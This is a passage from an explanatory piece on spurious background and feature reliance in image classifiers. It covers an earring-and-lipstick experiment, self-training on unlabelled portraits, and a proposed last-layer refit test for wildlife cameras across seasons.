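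The researchers also trained small networks on 1,000 portraits to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Information about the earrings was a separate input, and leaving it out lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for people who wore earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95% to 84% for those who wore both. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so this removed the feature only partially.

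More training data reduced the loss of accuracy in another of Khani and Liang's experiments. They also used the original model to label 50,000 unlabelled portraits, then trained a new model on those portraits without the earring input, which brought accuracy back to 83.2%. Wildlife cameras produce plenty of unlabelled pictures, so this method might work for them.

### Whether the repairs work across seasons

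None of these repair experiments used a real change of season. The closest one tested background swapping on computer-generated dogs, with snow as one of six backgrounds. Outdoors, the dogs' coats, the daylight and the mix of breeds might change with the snow, but in this test they did not.

The plant study by Ye and colleagues and the retraining at camera sites both covered real seasons, but neither isolates the effect of correcting a model's reliance on the background. The plants also changed colour, and retraining at the camera sites changed more than the backgrounds.

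Refitting only the last layer takes little compute, so researchers could start there. They could take a classifier trained in summer, refit its last layer on a few hundred winter pictures with the species balanced, and test it the following winter. For comparison, they could refit another copy on equally many new summer pictures, balanced the same way. If only the winter refit restored accuracy, the frozen layers must already have contained usable features, and the last layer's summer weights were wrong for winter. To find out whether snow was the reason, researchers would also need to test both versions on pictures of the same animals with the snow replaced.
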